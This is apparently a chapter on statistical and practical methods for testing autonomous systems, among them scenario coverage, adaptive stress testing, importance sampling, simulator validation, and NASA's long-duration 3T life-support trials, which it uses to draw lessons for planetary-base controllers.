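Another way to plan a test is to list the kinds of situation the system might meet and try several examples of each. Developers of automated cars call this scenario-based testing, and they often measure progress by coverage, the share of the list they have tried. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that even complete coverage does not tell developers how much risk remains. To estimate that, they have to weight each category by how common it is in service:

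θ = θ₁·Op₁ + θ₂·Op₂ + … + θₙ·Opₙ

Here θ is the overall probability of failure per situation, θᵢ is the probability of failure within category i, and Opᵢ is that category's share of real operation. The shares come from the operational profile, so a list of scenarios without their frequencies is not enough to calculate a failure rate.

It is also uncertain whether scenario-based testing finds more faults than sampling situations at their natural frequency. Zhao and colleagues compared the two with a simple model of a system that has one fault, which the developers remove completely if a test reveals it. If the fault causes failures with probability q, then after t randomly sampled tests the expected probability of failure is

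q(1 − q)ᵗ

With scenario-based testing it is

q(1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

where dᵢ is the chance that a test in category i reveals the fault and tᵢ is the number of tests in that category. Either method can come out ahead, depending on where the fault is.

Suppose testers of a base can run only 1,000 tests. They can sample situations at random or run 100 tests in each of ten categories. The table compares two possible faults, each confined to one category.

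| Where the fault is | Share of real operation | Chance of failure there | Chance that random tests find it | Chance that scenario tests find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from a power loss | 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| Routine monitoring | 90% | 0.2% | 84% | 18% |

The scenario tests almost certainly find the first fault and probably miss the second, which would cause 36 times as many failures in service. That would be a poor result for an office program, but on a base, a failure during a power loss may be so much more dangerous that the first fault is still the right one to look for. Testers therefore need to consider severity as well as frequency when they divide up their tests.

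Some faults cause failures so rarely that fixing them hardly improves reliability. Zhao and colleagues cite Edward Adams, who studied large IBM systems and found that over 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation.

### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Lists of test scenarios depend on what people can imagine. Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to find some of the scenarios. Researchers first developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Mykel Kochenderfer and others had applied it to automated cars by 2018.

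The search program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor noise, equipment faults and the behaviour of other vehicles. At each step it picks a disturbance and observes how the system responds. It receives a large reward if the run ends in failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance it used. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures using the most ordinary events it can. In mathematical terms, it looks for the sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, …, x_T that ends in failure and has the highest value of

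log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

where p is the probability of each disturbance given what has happened so far. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

Without the penalty, the search would tend to return failures too unlikely to be useful. Any base will fail if two converters and the battery all break in the same hour, but if each event has a probability of one in 1,000, the probability of all three is one in a billion. A clogged filter (one in 100), a drifting sensor (one in 100) and a postponed inspection (one in 10) might together do just as much harm, with a combined probability of one in 100,000. The penalty would make the search rank this combination higher, so engineers would learn about a weakness they could fix.

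The total risk includes every path to failure, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path. If a search reported a path with a probability of one in 100,000, and 200 other paths each had a probability of one in a million, those others together would be 20 times as likely as the reported path. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the system may be sound or the search may have looked in the wrong places. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, note that search programs based on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) tend to keep exploiting failures they have already found and leave much of the space unexplored. Their method accounts for how much data the program has about each part of the problem and combines simulators of different fidelity. They demonstrated it on a simple grid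 world, which is much less complex than a base.

### Importance sampling

Testers who make faults more common in simulation will see far more failures than would occur in real use, so they cannot use the raw failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure.

Suppose the fan in a carbon dioxide scrubber fails in one run in 1,000, and a carbon dioxide sensor sticks at a normal reading in one run in 1,000. The agent can handle either fault alone. When both happen, it doesn't detect the rising carbon dioxide, and the run ends in failure. If the faults are independent, ordinary sampling would produce this failure about once in a million runs.

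The testers could instead make each fault occur in half the runs, so that a quarter of the runs contain both. The estimator is

estimate = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of runs and xᵢ stands for the conditions in run i. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The probability of those conditions is p(xᵢ) in real operation and q(xᵢ) in the test. For a run with both faults, the weight p/q is

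(0.001 × 0.001)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁶

In 1,000 runs, the testers can expect about 250 failures. With 250 failures, the estimate is 250 × 4 × 10⁻⁶/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which is the true value. Its standard error is about 5.5 percent, and ordinary sampling would need about 333 million runs to be as precise.

This precision applies only to the failure the testers anticipated. About 250 of the 1,000 runs contain neither fault, and only those resemble a normal day. Even if all of them pass, the upper bound from the previous section allows a failure rate of up to about 1.2 percent in normal runs, which is 12,000 times the rate the testers set out to measure. Testers who concentrate on rare faults therefore also need a separate test of routine operation.

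The estimate also depends on the value of p, which the testers supply. Suppose the fan and the sensor share a power supply, so that one fan failure in ten comes with a stuck sensor. Each fault still occurs in one run in 1,000, but the pair now occurs in one run in 10,000, so the true failure rate is 100 times the estimate. The results would not reveal this, because the testers switched the two faults on and off independently, and the agent responds to the pair the same way whatever caused it.

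Wrong fault frequencies cause similar errors. If each fault is three times as common as the testers believed, the pair is nine times as common. The testers can correct this without new runs by recalculating the weights when they get better figures. For a base on another planet, though, good figures may not exist until the equipment has spent years there.

The test must also include every condition that contributes to a failure. If the testers had never made the sensor stick, the pair would never have occurred and the estimate would have been zero.

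### A faster test of automated cars

The toy example has two faults, but real traffic has thousands of variables, and nobody can work out by hand which ones to make more common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose them.

The researchers began with simulated traffic in which the cars behave as they do in recordings of real driving. The network then controlled the cars around the automated one. It let them drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments it made one of them do something dangerous, with a probability it had learned. They weighted each resulting crash by how likely the same events were in normal traffic.

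Training was difficult because crashes are so rare that almost all the training data contain no useful information about them. The team's method, called dense reinforcement learning, trains only on moments when a crash is a realistic possibility within, for example, the next second. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining 0.7 percent learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

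In each test of the basic experiment, the automated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. Measuring its crash rate to within about 30 percent took 190 million tests (76 million simulated kilometres) in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 tests (36,000 kilometres) with the trained network, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also ran the method with a real car on two test tracks, where the car's software reacted to virtual traffic.

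The crash rate in the trained traffic was 3.2 per 1,000 tests, about 20,000 times the rate in normal traffic. The speed-up was smaller than 20,000-fold because the crashes had unequal weights, which made each one less informative than an ordinary crash. At the reported rates, the 190 million tests in normal traffic would contain about 30 crashes, and the 91,000 tests in trained traffic would contain about 290.

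When the team trained the network in a more conventional way, the raw crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate came out too low. The team could tell because they had run 234 million tests in normal traffic to compare it with. A team that used importance sampling because it could not run that many tests might have accepted the estimate and judged the car safer than it was.

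Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same result as their simulation of normal traffic. This doesn't show that the simulation gives the same result as a real road. They built the simulation from a large stock of driving data, which designers of a planetary base don't have. Their basic test also lasts only about 15 seconds at highway speed, so like any short run it cannot reveal faults that take longer to develop.

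### The same tests in simulation and on a track

A simulator can produce a failure only if its builders included the cause. The best way to find what they omitted is to run the same tests in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source driving program. They made a detailed virtual copy of the test track in Concord, California.

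The scenario was a right turn at a junction where a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and carries on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the pedestrian hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated runs, about 2 percent were unsafe. The researchers picked seven cases to repeat on the track with a dummy on a moving platform: two that were unsafe in simulation, two that were comfortably safe and three that were safe but had settings close to those of unsafe runs.

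| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but with settings close to unsafe runs | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 5 | 0 |

The simulation was good at finding unsafe runs. Only one simulated run in 50 was unsafe, but more than half of the track runs chosen for their danger were. The team needed eight people and half a day to set up the track, then another half a day for about 25 runs, so choosing the tests at random would have wasted most of the effort.

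The track tests are much weaker evidence that a safe result in simulation means a safe result on the road. Fourteen of the 15 runs in the two safe groups stayed safe, but even if the runs were independent, that result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to 28 percent of such runs being unsafe. In the one unsafe run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, which the team described as a very near miss. In simulation it had stayed 5.85 metres away, the second-largest distance of the seven cases. Despite that large distance, there had been a warning sign, because small changes to the settings had produced unsafe runs.

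Some of the differences came from the track equipment. For instance, a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To separate these errors from the simulator's own, Fremont and colleagues measured what happened in four track runs and re-simulated each one five times. The car's real and simulated paths still differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds where they were furthest apart. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model the slight uphill slope. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed from each other. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

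The team also looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In four, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In the fifth, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and a collision followed. Planning errors like the switching in the first four are the easiest to reproduce in a simulator because they depend mostly on the software. Perception errors depend on details such as how densely the laser scanner's points cover an object, which the team listed among the things their simulator might have got wrong.

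### Rating a simulator

Fremont and colleagues had a car and a track to compare with their simulator. Engineers often have to rely on a model without that, and NASA has a standard, NASA-STD-7009, for judging how far to trust one. The first edition, issued in 2008, has eight credibility factors, which analysts score from 0 to 4:

- verification: whether the program solves its equations correctly
- validation: whether its results match the real world
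- input pedigree: how good the data going into it are
- results uncertainty: how well the analysts know the possible error
- results robustness: how much the answer changes when the inputs do
- use history: how well the model has done in similar work
- management: how carefully the team controls changes to the model
- people qualifications: whether the people using it have the right training and experience

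The scores help a decision maker see where a model is weak, and a high score on one factor does not make up for a low score on another. A simulator of a lunar base might score well on verification and management, but it can hardly score well on validation until there is a lunar base to compare it with. The scale does not convert the scores into a failure rate, and a model with good scores could still give a rate ten times too low.

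Zhao and colleagues proposed a measure that deals with failure rates directly. They call it Risk Estimation Fidelity. Testers estimate the probability of failure from real tests and again from simulated ones, using the same statistical method. The simulator passes if

Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where θ̂ₛ is the simulated estimate, θ̂ᵣ is the real one, ε is the largest difference the testers will accept, and 1 − α is the confidence they require.

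In an invented example from the paper, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The testers want 95 percent confidence that the two rates differ by at most two percentage points. They get only 83 percent, so the simulator fails. Another 2,000 simulated scenarios raise the confidence to 91 percent, still not enough. The testers then improve the simulator, get 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, and narrowly pass. They run 50,000 more scenarios with the approved simulator. After allowing for a two-point difference between the simulated and real rates, they conclude with 90 percent confidence that the real rate is between 0.7 and 5.0 percent.

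In this example, the 50,000 simulated scenarios add nothing to the estimate. By the same normal approximation, the original 500 real scenarios already give a 90 percent range of about 2.1 to 4.7 percent, which is narrower at both ends than the range obtained with the simulator. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller ε would make the final range more useful. But a smaller ε requires more real data, because simulation cannot reduce the sampling error in the real estimate. For a failure that happens once in a million runs, an ε small enough to be useful would take millions of real runs, which would leave little need for the simulator.

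Risk Estimation Fidelity is more promising for events that happen often enough in reality to count, such as alarms or manual interventions on a base, but it can still mislead. If engineers adjust the simulator until it matches a set of real results, they need new real results to check it fairly. The simulated and real rates can also agree while the failures behind them are completely different. And the test gives equal weight to missing real hazards and producing false ones, although missing real hazards is far more dangerous. The paper notes the last two problems.

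### What HabSim leaves out

HabSim illustrates these limits well because its developers describe its simplifications clearly. It models the structure and its covering of lunar soil, the power supply, the air temperature and pressure, the equipment that regulates them, and the communication network. It also models how these systems affect each other, so a hole in the wall can lead to a power shortage. This is useful for testing an autonomous agent because damage in one system often causes trouble in another.

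Azimi and colleagues list humidity, water recovery, inventory and consumable resources among the features users could add. Without them, an agent cannot run out of water or spare parts, however badly it plans. The simulator does include dust building up on solar panels and radiators, the kind of slow process that matters on a long mission. But the 2,500-second limit in RETHi's manual keeps a single run to about 42 minutes, even shorter than CASE's four hours.

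HabSim also makes running the base easier than it would be in reality. All but one of its fault detectors receive the exact condition of the equipment they monitor, while the other has to detect structural damage from vibration data. The repair agent always has enough power and never botches a repair. On a real base, much of the difficulty in an emergency is working out what has broken and whether the repair has worked. An agent could run the simulated base very well without being good at either. Users can add noise, drift or bias to the sensors, which makes the test somewhat harder.

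Another gap is that none of the subsystems represents the crew's bodies, so the simulated repairs would continue in the same way whether the crew were alive or dead. In the sample scenario, the crew are in the sealed half of the base, where the paper gives the pressure as 0.72 × 10⁴ pascals. That is about 7 percent of sea-level pressure on Earth, and nobody could survive it without a spacesuit. The figure may well be a misprint, since the paper describes the crew as safe there and says the main inconvenience is that they may have to miss meals and experiments. Testers who want to make a claim about crew safety would have to set their own pass criteria for pressure and temperature.

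HabSim also represents a base at one-fifth scale, to match a physical model in the institute's laboratory. A dome with one-fifth of the dimensions holds 1/125 of the air, so a hole of a given size empties it much faster. An agent in HabSim therefore has less time to respond to a leak than it would in the full-sized base. The developers checked their simplified models against more detailed ones and found that the simplification did little harm, but this check didn't test whether the detailed models are accurate for the Moon.

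### From the laboratory to the space station

Missing conditions can be a problem even in tests that use real equipment. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) reports on an autonomous controller that ran first in a laboratory and then on the outside of the International Space Station. Mousist is reporting his own results, and he works for Thales Alenia Space, which developed the controller.

ASTREA keeps a computer from overheating while getting as much work out of it as possible. One program, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusts the speed of 15 processor cores and switches them on or off. A small language model occasionally reviews the results and recommends how much the first program should experiment with new settings. The language model takes between 40 seconds and more than eight minutes to answer, so it has no part in moment-to-moment control.

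In the laboratory, Mousist compared ASTREA with the same controller without the language model. Over 24 hours, the computer exceeded its temperature limit an average of 51 times with the language model and 89 times without it. In the first orbital test, ASTREA did worse, averaging 82 violations compared with 66 without the language model, and the computer also did less work.

Mousist attributes this to timing. In the laboratory, the temperature changed gradually and the language model reviewed an hour of data at a time. The station circles the Earth every 90 minutes, with about 45 minutes in sunlight and 45 in shadow. For the first orbital test, he shortened the review period to 15 minutes, but the station had sometimes moved into different conditions by the time the language model answered, so the advice was out of date. He then set the review period to 90 minutes, so that each recommendation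 drew on one whole orbit and applied to the next. The average number of violations fell to 22, a third of the number without the language model.

The improvement in the second test is fairly convincing, but the first test does not convincingly show that the first version made things worse. Its results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 24 and 33, so the difference of 16 between the averages could easily be chance. The timing explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The laboratory equipment had fans and the station equipment had only a passive heat pipe, so the two settings differed in cooling as well as in the pace of temperature changes.

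The laboratory results also depended on the length of the test. During the first four hours, ASTREA kept the computer within its limit for stretches 67 percent longer than those of the controller without the language model. Over the full 24 hours, the advantage was only 5 percent, because the simpler controller gradually learned to perform almost as well. A four-hour test would have correctly shown that the language model helped, but would have greatly overstated its benefit over a full day.

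The computer, its software and the heat it produced were all real in the laboratory, so most of the usual doubts about simulation did not apply. But the laboratory did not reproduce the regular heating and cooling of an orbit. For that, Mousist would have needed a chamber without fans that heated and cooled the computer on a 90-minute cycle.

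## Ground tests that ran for months

ASTREA's results over a full day in Mousist's laboratory differed from those of its first four hours. Between 1995 and 2002, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston ran life-support software on real equipment for much longer, in one case 450 days. People lived inside the system during two of the tests. Pete Bonasso helped write the software, so these tests are the closest real comparison with the four-hour run of CASE.

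### The 3T architecture

All the tests used an architecture called 3T, after its three tiers. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery describe it in *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System*, their account of the last and best documented test. The tiers are much like CASE's three layers. The bottom tier consists of "skills", small programs that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and heaters. The middle tier is a sequencer, which carries out procedures by switching skills on and off, and the top tier is a planner.

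*Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution*, by Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, shows how the tiers would divide the job of managing oxygen. The planner decides things such as when to plant wheat and how much oxygen to store for burning waste. The middle tier keeps the oxygen in each chamber within a safe range, since too much is a fire hazard and too little harms people. The bottom tier runs the equipment that concentrates, stores and injects the gas.

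The procedures check the equipment as they run. To turn a valve, the sequencer first checks whether the valve is already in the right position, and if so it counts the step as done. Otherwise it activates the skill that turns the valve and waits for a sensor to confirm the new position. If the confirmation does not arrive in time, the step fails.

Each tier must also detect its own failures and report them to the tier above, a principle the designers call "cognizant failure". A skill that cannot hold a required pressure reports this to the sequencer. The sequencer tries another method and, if nothing works, puts the equipment into a safe state. The planner can then make a new plan.

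Engineers originally developed 3T for robots that never ran for more than a few hours at a time, so running it for months was new to the engineers.

### Two tests with people inside

| Test | Length | What the software did | Who depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat chamber, 1995 | 15 days | Monitored the wheat and issued warnings | One man, indirectly |
| Closed habitat, 1997 | 91 days, 73 of them with 3T | Moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between chambers and tanks | Four people, in part |
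| Biological water processor, about 1998–1999 | 450 days | Ran one stage of water treatment | No crew |
| Integrated water recovery, 2001–2002 | 282 days in the main run | Ran four connected stages of water treatment | No crew |

In the 1995 test, a man lived in an airlock connected to a ten-foot-wide chamber of wheat, which absorbed his carbon dioxide and produced oxygen for him. 3T monitored the wheat's climate and nutrients and warned the staff of problems, so the test evaluated it more as an alarm system than as an autonomous controller. The man's safety depended on the plants and on the people who responded to the warnings.

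The software had much more to do in the 1997 test. Two men and two women spent 91 days in a sealed chamber, from 19 September to 19 December, according to *Performance of the Physicochemical Air Revitalization System* (1998). Machines recycled the air for three of them, and wheat in a separate chamber did so for the fourth. An incinerator burned the crew's faeces to make carbon dioxide for the wheat, and the crew baked bread from the harvest, as Edeen and Pickering (1998) report in *Biological and Physical-Chemical Life Support Systems Integration*.

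3T moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew chamber, the plant chamber, the airlock and the storage tanks. Its planner scheduled incineration, planting and harvesting, which competed for the same airlock. The crew also drank recycled water throughout, as Pickering and Edeen (1998) explain in *Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project Phase III Water Recovery System Operation*, but 3T did not run the water recovery system.

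The software had also been tested in simulation. *Interactive Simulation-Based Testing of Product Gas Transfer Integrated Monitoring and Control Software* (Malin, Fleming and Hatfield, 1998) describes tests of the sequencer against models of the chambers, tanks, pumps and incinerator. The models covered the processing and movement of gases, but one of the surprises in the long tests involved the crops. Nutrients leached away and wheat crops died, so people had to plant extra crops and adjust the nutrients by hand.

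Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues write in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* that the 3T controller ran around the clock for 73 days, but this leaves 18 days of the test unexplained. The engineers brought the tiers into service one at a time, starting from the bottom, which may explain some of the gap. If no dangerous failure occurred in the 73 days, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such failures would be about one every 24 days. That is far lower than CASE's bound of one every 80 minutes, but still about 2,000 times the target rate for the 500-day mission.

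### How much work the software saved

The clearest benefit in 1997 was a lighter workload. In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support control workstation. With 3T, gas transfer took six to eight hours of shift work a week. Each incineration took another six hours and each harvest another three.

Of the extra jobs, incineration every four days added about 10.5 hours a week, and harvests every 16 to 20 days added about one more hour. That brings the total to 18 to 20 hours a week, compared with at least 112 before. This is still a large saving, but the two figures may not cover the same work, since the older one is for the whole life-support workstation and the newer one is only for gas transfer.

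Bonasso and colleagues recall that, despite the saving, teams still kept watch in three eight-hour shifts in all the tests before the water recovery test, because other parts of the life support were not automated. Inside the chamber, the crew spent roughly an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair, with engineers available outside at all hours. *The Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project Phase III 90-day Test* (1998), the crew's own account by Lewis, Packham and colleagues, covers maintenance and repair as one of its three main subjects. Dorais and colleagues point out that the test used only a small part of the equipment a Mars base would need.

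People could take over any tier. For example, an engineer could switch off the automatic transfer of oxygen, redirect the flow by hand and later return control to the software. The software did not override manual commands, and it adapted when someone removed a sensor for calibration. It could also prompt the engineers for laboratory results that no sensor could provide. These features are sensible, but they make it harder to tell how the system would have performed without the engineers.

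### The water tests and their dates

For the 450-day test, the team used only the bottom two tiers to control a biological water processor, in which microbes break down waste. *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) dates the test to 1998–1999, while Bonasso and colleagues put it in the summer of 1999. The earlier dates are more plausible, because a 450-day test that began that summer would have lasted until at least late August 2000, months after the team had started up equipment for the next test.

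The next test connected four treatment stages. Microbes removed organic compounds and ammonia, and a reverse osmosis unit then forced the water through membranes to remove salts. An evaporator recovered more water from the leftover brine, and in the final stage resin beds and ultraviolet light made the water fit to drink. The controller handled more than 200 sensors and actuators. Volunteers supplied urine and washing water, and the team added a prepared solution to represent moisture from breath. The goal was to produce drinkable water for at least six months (Campbell, Finger and colleagues, 2003, *Integrated Water Recovery System Test*).

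Before the hardware arrived, the team tried the procedures on a simulation of it. They wrote the initial software in about four and a half months. They then tested the first two stages together from April 2000 and ran all four from December.

Bonasso and colleagues describe the test as lasting 12 months in one place and 16 months in another, and their uptime figure covers 6,768 hours, or 282 days. These figures can all be right. The full test began in January 2001, but the resin beds lasted so long that each phase looked likely to take three months instead of the expected 30 to 40 days. The team cut the beds to a third of their size and started again in March. The last phase ended on 25 December, about 12 months after the January start. The equipment then ran for a separate study of antibiotics until 15 April 2002, nearly 16 months after the January start. The uptime figure probably covers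 only the restarted test, since 282 days before 25 December is 18 March.

### Problems that took weeks to appear

The reverse osmosis unit took about four and a half hours to complete one cycle, so a four-hour test would have ended before the first cycle finished. At first, the software cleaned the membranes after every eight cycles, or 36 hours, by reversing the flow. The engineers saw that the water tended to get worse towards the end of that period. They needed more than a week and a half of experiments to settle on cleaning every four cycles. With new membranes or different flow rates, they sometimes had to find a new setting within a month.

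The engineers could easily have missed the cleaning in their records, because it took no more than four minutes and the log saved data only every five. They had to add a detector that used readings taken every 15 seconds and marked each cleaning in the log. A brief fault could have gone unrecorded in the same way.

Clogging was a more serious problem. The microbes grew on the insides of eight sets of narrow tubes and gradually blocked them. If one tube clogged, more water went through the others, and the pressure could tear healthy microbes off the walls. Staff cleared the tubes by raising the airflow for several minutes. As the growth matured, they had to do this more often, eventually at night and on weekends. When they were late, a tube clogged.

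About halfway through the test, the engineer in charge of the microbes asked whether the software could take over. Bonasso's team wrote a scheduler that checked the pressures every hour, ranked the tubes by pressure and by how long ago each was last cleared, and blew air through them. By the end, it was clearing one tube an hour, day and night, and people still had to help clear a few tubes by hand. Bonasso and colleagues believe the microbes would not have survived the second half of the test without the scheduler. A shorter test might have ended before anyone knew the system needed the scheduler.

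Other problems came from slow changes in the equipment. Sensor readings drifted, and engineers had to recalibrate the sensors and update the equations that converted their signals. Some devices took several seconds longer to start than before, so procedures that waited a fixed time began to report failures. Pressure sensors, flow meters, a blower and the main reverse osmosis pump deteriorated. The symptoms came and went, and for about six months neither the water engineers nor the software engineers had enough experience to tell whether a fault was in the hardware or the software.

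Ageing equipment could also expose a flaw in the software. The final treatment stage kept a running average of the organic carbon in the clean water tank. When the water was too dirty, the software sent it back for another pass, and the average stopped updating because nothing was entering the tank. These episodes were short at first, so the flaw did little harm. As the membranes and the evaporator's wicks wore out, the episodes became longer and more frequent, and the average became less accurate. The team had to write a new procedure that estimated how much water would have reached the tank.

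Every program the team installed leaked memory, meaning that it kept small amounts of memory it no longer needed. Ordinary testing had not revealed the leaks because their effects took weeks to build up. Bonasso and colleagues recommend measuring memory use over several days before delivery. This would be easy to add to any simulated test and would give early warning of a failure that might otherwise take months to happen.

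### Small faults with large effects

The microbes could survive only five or six hours without fresh waste water. In the spring of 2000, a power supply in one of the control computers began to fail. The computer would restart and set the pump speeds to zero. When this happened after the last check of the evening, at about 11 p.m., staff found the microbes dead in the morning. The first time, they needed two weeks to grow new ones.

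The fault was hard to trace because the system would run for days between restarts. The water team assigned people to watch it around the clock. After a bad weekend, they stopped using the software and ran the equipment at fixed settings, because they judged that a pump was much less likely to fail than the controller. After the software team replaced the power supply, the water team waited two weeks before using the controller again. They kept the night shifts until the controller caught a pump failure. Seeing the software deal with a failure seems to have persuaded them more than seeing it run without trouble.

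Another chain of failures began about once every six weeks, when the network delivered a corrupted packet that made the sequencer stop reading messages. Unread messages piled up on the communication server, which crashed after about an hour. The crash stopped the programs that ran the skills, and the pumps and valves stayed at the last settings they had received.

This damaged equipment twice. In one case, a pump emptied its tank and then pushed air into the resin beds, which staff had to repack by hand. In the other, the reverse osmosis unit drained its feed tank and drew air into its membranes at high pressure, which ruined them. The principle of reporting failures upwards did not help, because the tier that should have received the reports had already stopped.

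The remedy was a watchdog timer, which triggers a protective action when a program has sent no signal for too long. If the skills received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, they put their part of the system into a safe state, for instance by switching off heaters and pumps. This protected the equipment from network failures for the rest of the test. At a rate of one faulty packet every six weeks, a four-hour run would have about a one in 250 chance of including one, while a 500-day mission would have about 12 on average.

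The team also had to restart the system often. The building lost power five or six times, and hardware failures stopped the system about 25 times. To speed up recovery, the engineers wrote a procedure that saved the whole system's state every 30 seconds. If the reverse osmosis unit had stopped 20 minutes into a phase, the sequencer could set the valves for that phase, check the pumps, move the timer forward 20 minutes and resume the phase.

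This is the checkpointing that CASE lacked in 2018. The older system also avoided the other half of CASE's restart problem, because its procedures skipped completed steps. Bonasso worked on both systems, so the later team had access to the solution. Developers can learn a lot from a long test of one system, but the next system benefits only if they build those lessons into it and test them again.

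### What 98.75 percent uptime means

Bonasso and colleagues call the test "a resounding success". The software ran unattended for 6,684 of the 6,768 hours, or 98.75 percent, which beat the software team's goal of 95 percent. They put the downtime at about six hours a month, although 84 hours over 282 days is closer to nine. The result is impressive for experimental equipment that engineers were still changing.

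Uptime of 98.75 percent is harder to judge as a standard for life support. It allows about 110 hours of outage in a year, or 150 hours during a 500-day mission. Whether those hours are dangerous depends on how they are spread out. The microbes could have survived 84 separate one-hour outages, but a single seven-hour outage could have killed them.

The same is true of people. Suppose carbon dioxide removal stopped for 84 hours in a row in BioSim's default cabin, with six people inside. By the rule of thumb used earlier for CASE, the concentration would rise to about 0.8 percent, which is unhealthy but survivable. In a cabin a tenth of that size, it would pass 7 percent, enough to make people lose consciousness. If the 84 hours were instead spread over nine months as one-hour outages, the crew would probably not notice in either cabin, though the uptime would be the same in all these cases.

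Uptime also doesn't show what the equipment does during an outage. The two crashes that damaged the resin beds and the membranes may have added only a few hours to the total downtime. Other stoppages did no harm, because the stages could shut down in an orderly way. When the reverse osmosis unit stopped, the evaporator and the final stage ran out of water to treat and went into standby. Water rose in the tank upstream of the unit, so the first stage slowed its feed pump until the pump stopped. A safety assessment would need to count the harmful outages separately and record how long the crew had to respond to each.

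### What the engineers contributed

From February 2001, the water system ran "unattended", meaning that nobody watched it continuously. Biswas and colleagues describe a change from constant watching and frequent commands to supervisory monitoring, in which automation does the routine control and a person checks it and steps in when needed. A software engineer checked the system remotely every six hours, including at weekends, and staff worked in the laboratory during the day, changing filters, calibrating sensors, replacing worn parts and clearing tubes. During the test, the software team replaced almost every computer in the control system.

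The engineers also kept changing the software during the test. The sequencer could load a revised procedure while the equipment was running, so they could fix problems without stopping the test. After the first month, they discussed changes with the water team at a weekly meeting before installing them. This was a good way to develop a controller, but the software had changed by the end of the test, so the 6,768 hours cannot all count as evidence for the final version.

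Some of the work was keeping the automation and the staff from interfering with each other. When staff cleared the tubes by hand, the pressure often fell low enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. The engineers added a button that suspended the shutdown for 20 minutes while still showing the warning. A crew on Mars would have to find and fix such conflicts themselves or wait for instructions from Earth, possibly after months of rarely using the controls.

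The tests also give little information about emergencies. Bonasso and colleagues describe faults that happened to occur, so the record covers worn pumps and network errors in detail but doesn't show how 3T would have handled a fire or a punctured wall. In the water tests, the team could lose equipment and time to a failure, but no crew relied on the water. The four people in the 1997 habitat relied partly on 3T for their air, but they were in a building in Houston with engineers outside.

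Each test used a single installation, so the results could depend on one bad power supply or one unusually good set of resin beds. 3T later controlled other equipment, including a wastewater distiller in a year-long test that Bonasso reports in *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing*. That test adds to the experience with the architecture, but its hours cannot simply be added to the earlier ones because the distiller had different hardware and procedures. In *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support*, Jones (2019), an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, contrasts the space station's single life-support system with cars, whose makers have developed the controls over many generations and tens of millions of vehicles.

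Jones also reports that NASA moved away from this kind of automation. In 2004, the specification for the station's water recovery system required automatic fault detection and recovery, but NASA dropped the requirement two years later because it was too difficult to implement. After life-support equipment on the station had problems in orbit, the agency focused on making individual units more reliable and easier to maintain. The water test in Houston offers some support for that choice, since hardware failures stopped it about once every 11 to 15 days. Better planning software would not have prevented those failures, although software that could save its state and resume made them much less disruptive.

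## Failures that appeared only in service

The engineers in Houston could walk up to a failing pump and replace it. In service, a slow fault may first cause trouble when nobody can step in quickly. A Patriot missile battery, the Mars rover Spirit and Boeing's Starliner capsule all failed this way. The Boeing 787 had a similar fault, but engineers found it in a laboratory after airlines had begun flying the aircraft.

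### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery, which combines a radar, a control computer and missile launchers, was guarding the nearby air base but did not fire at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

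When the radar detects an object that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The system then processes signals only from that area, called the range gate.

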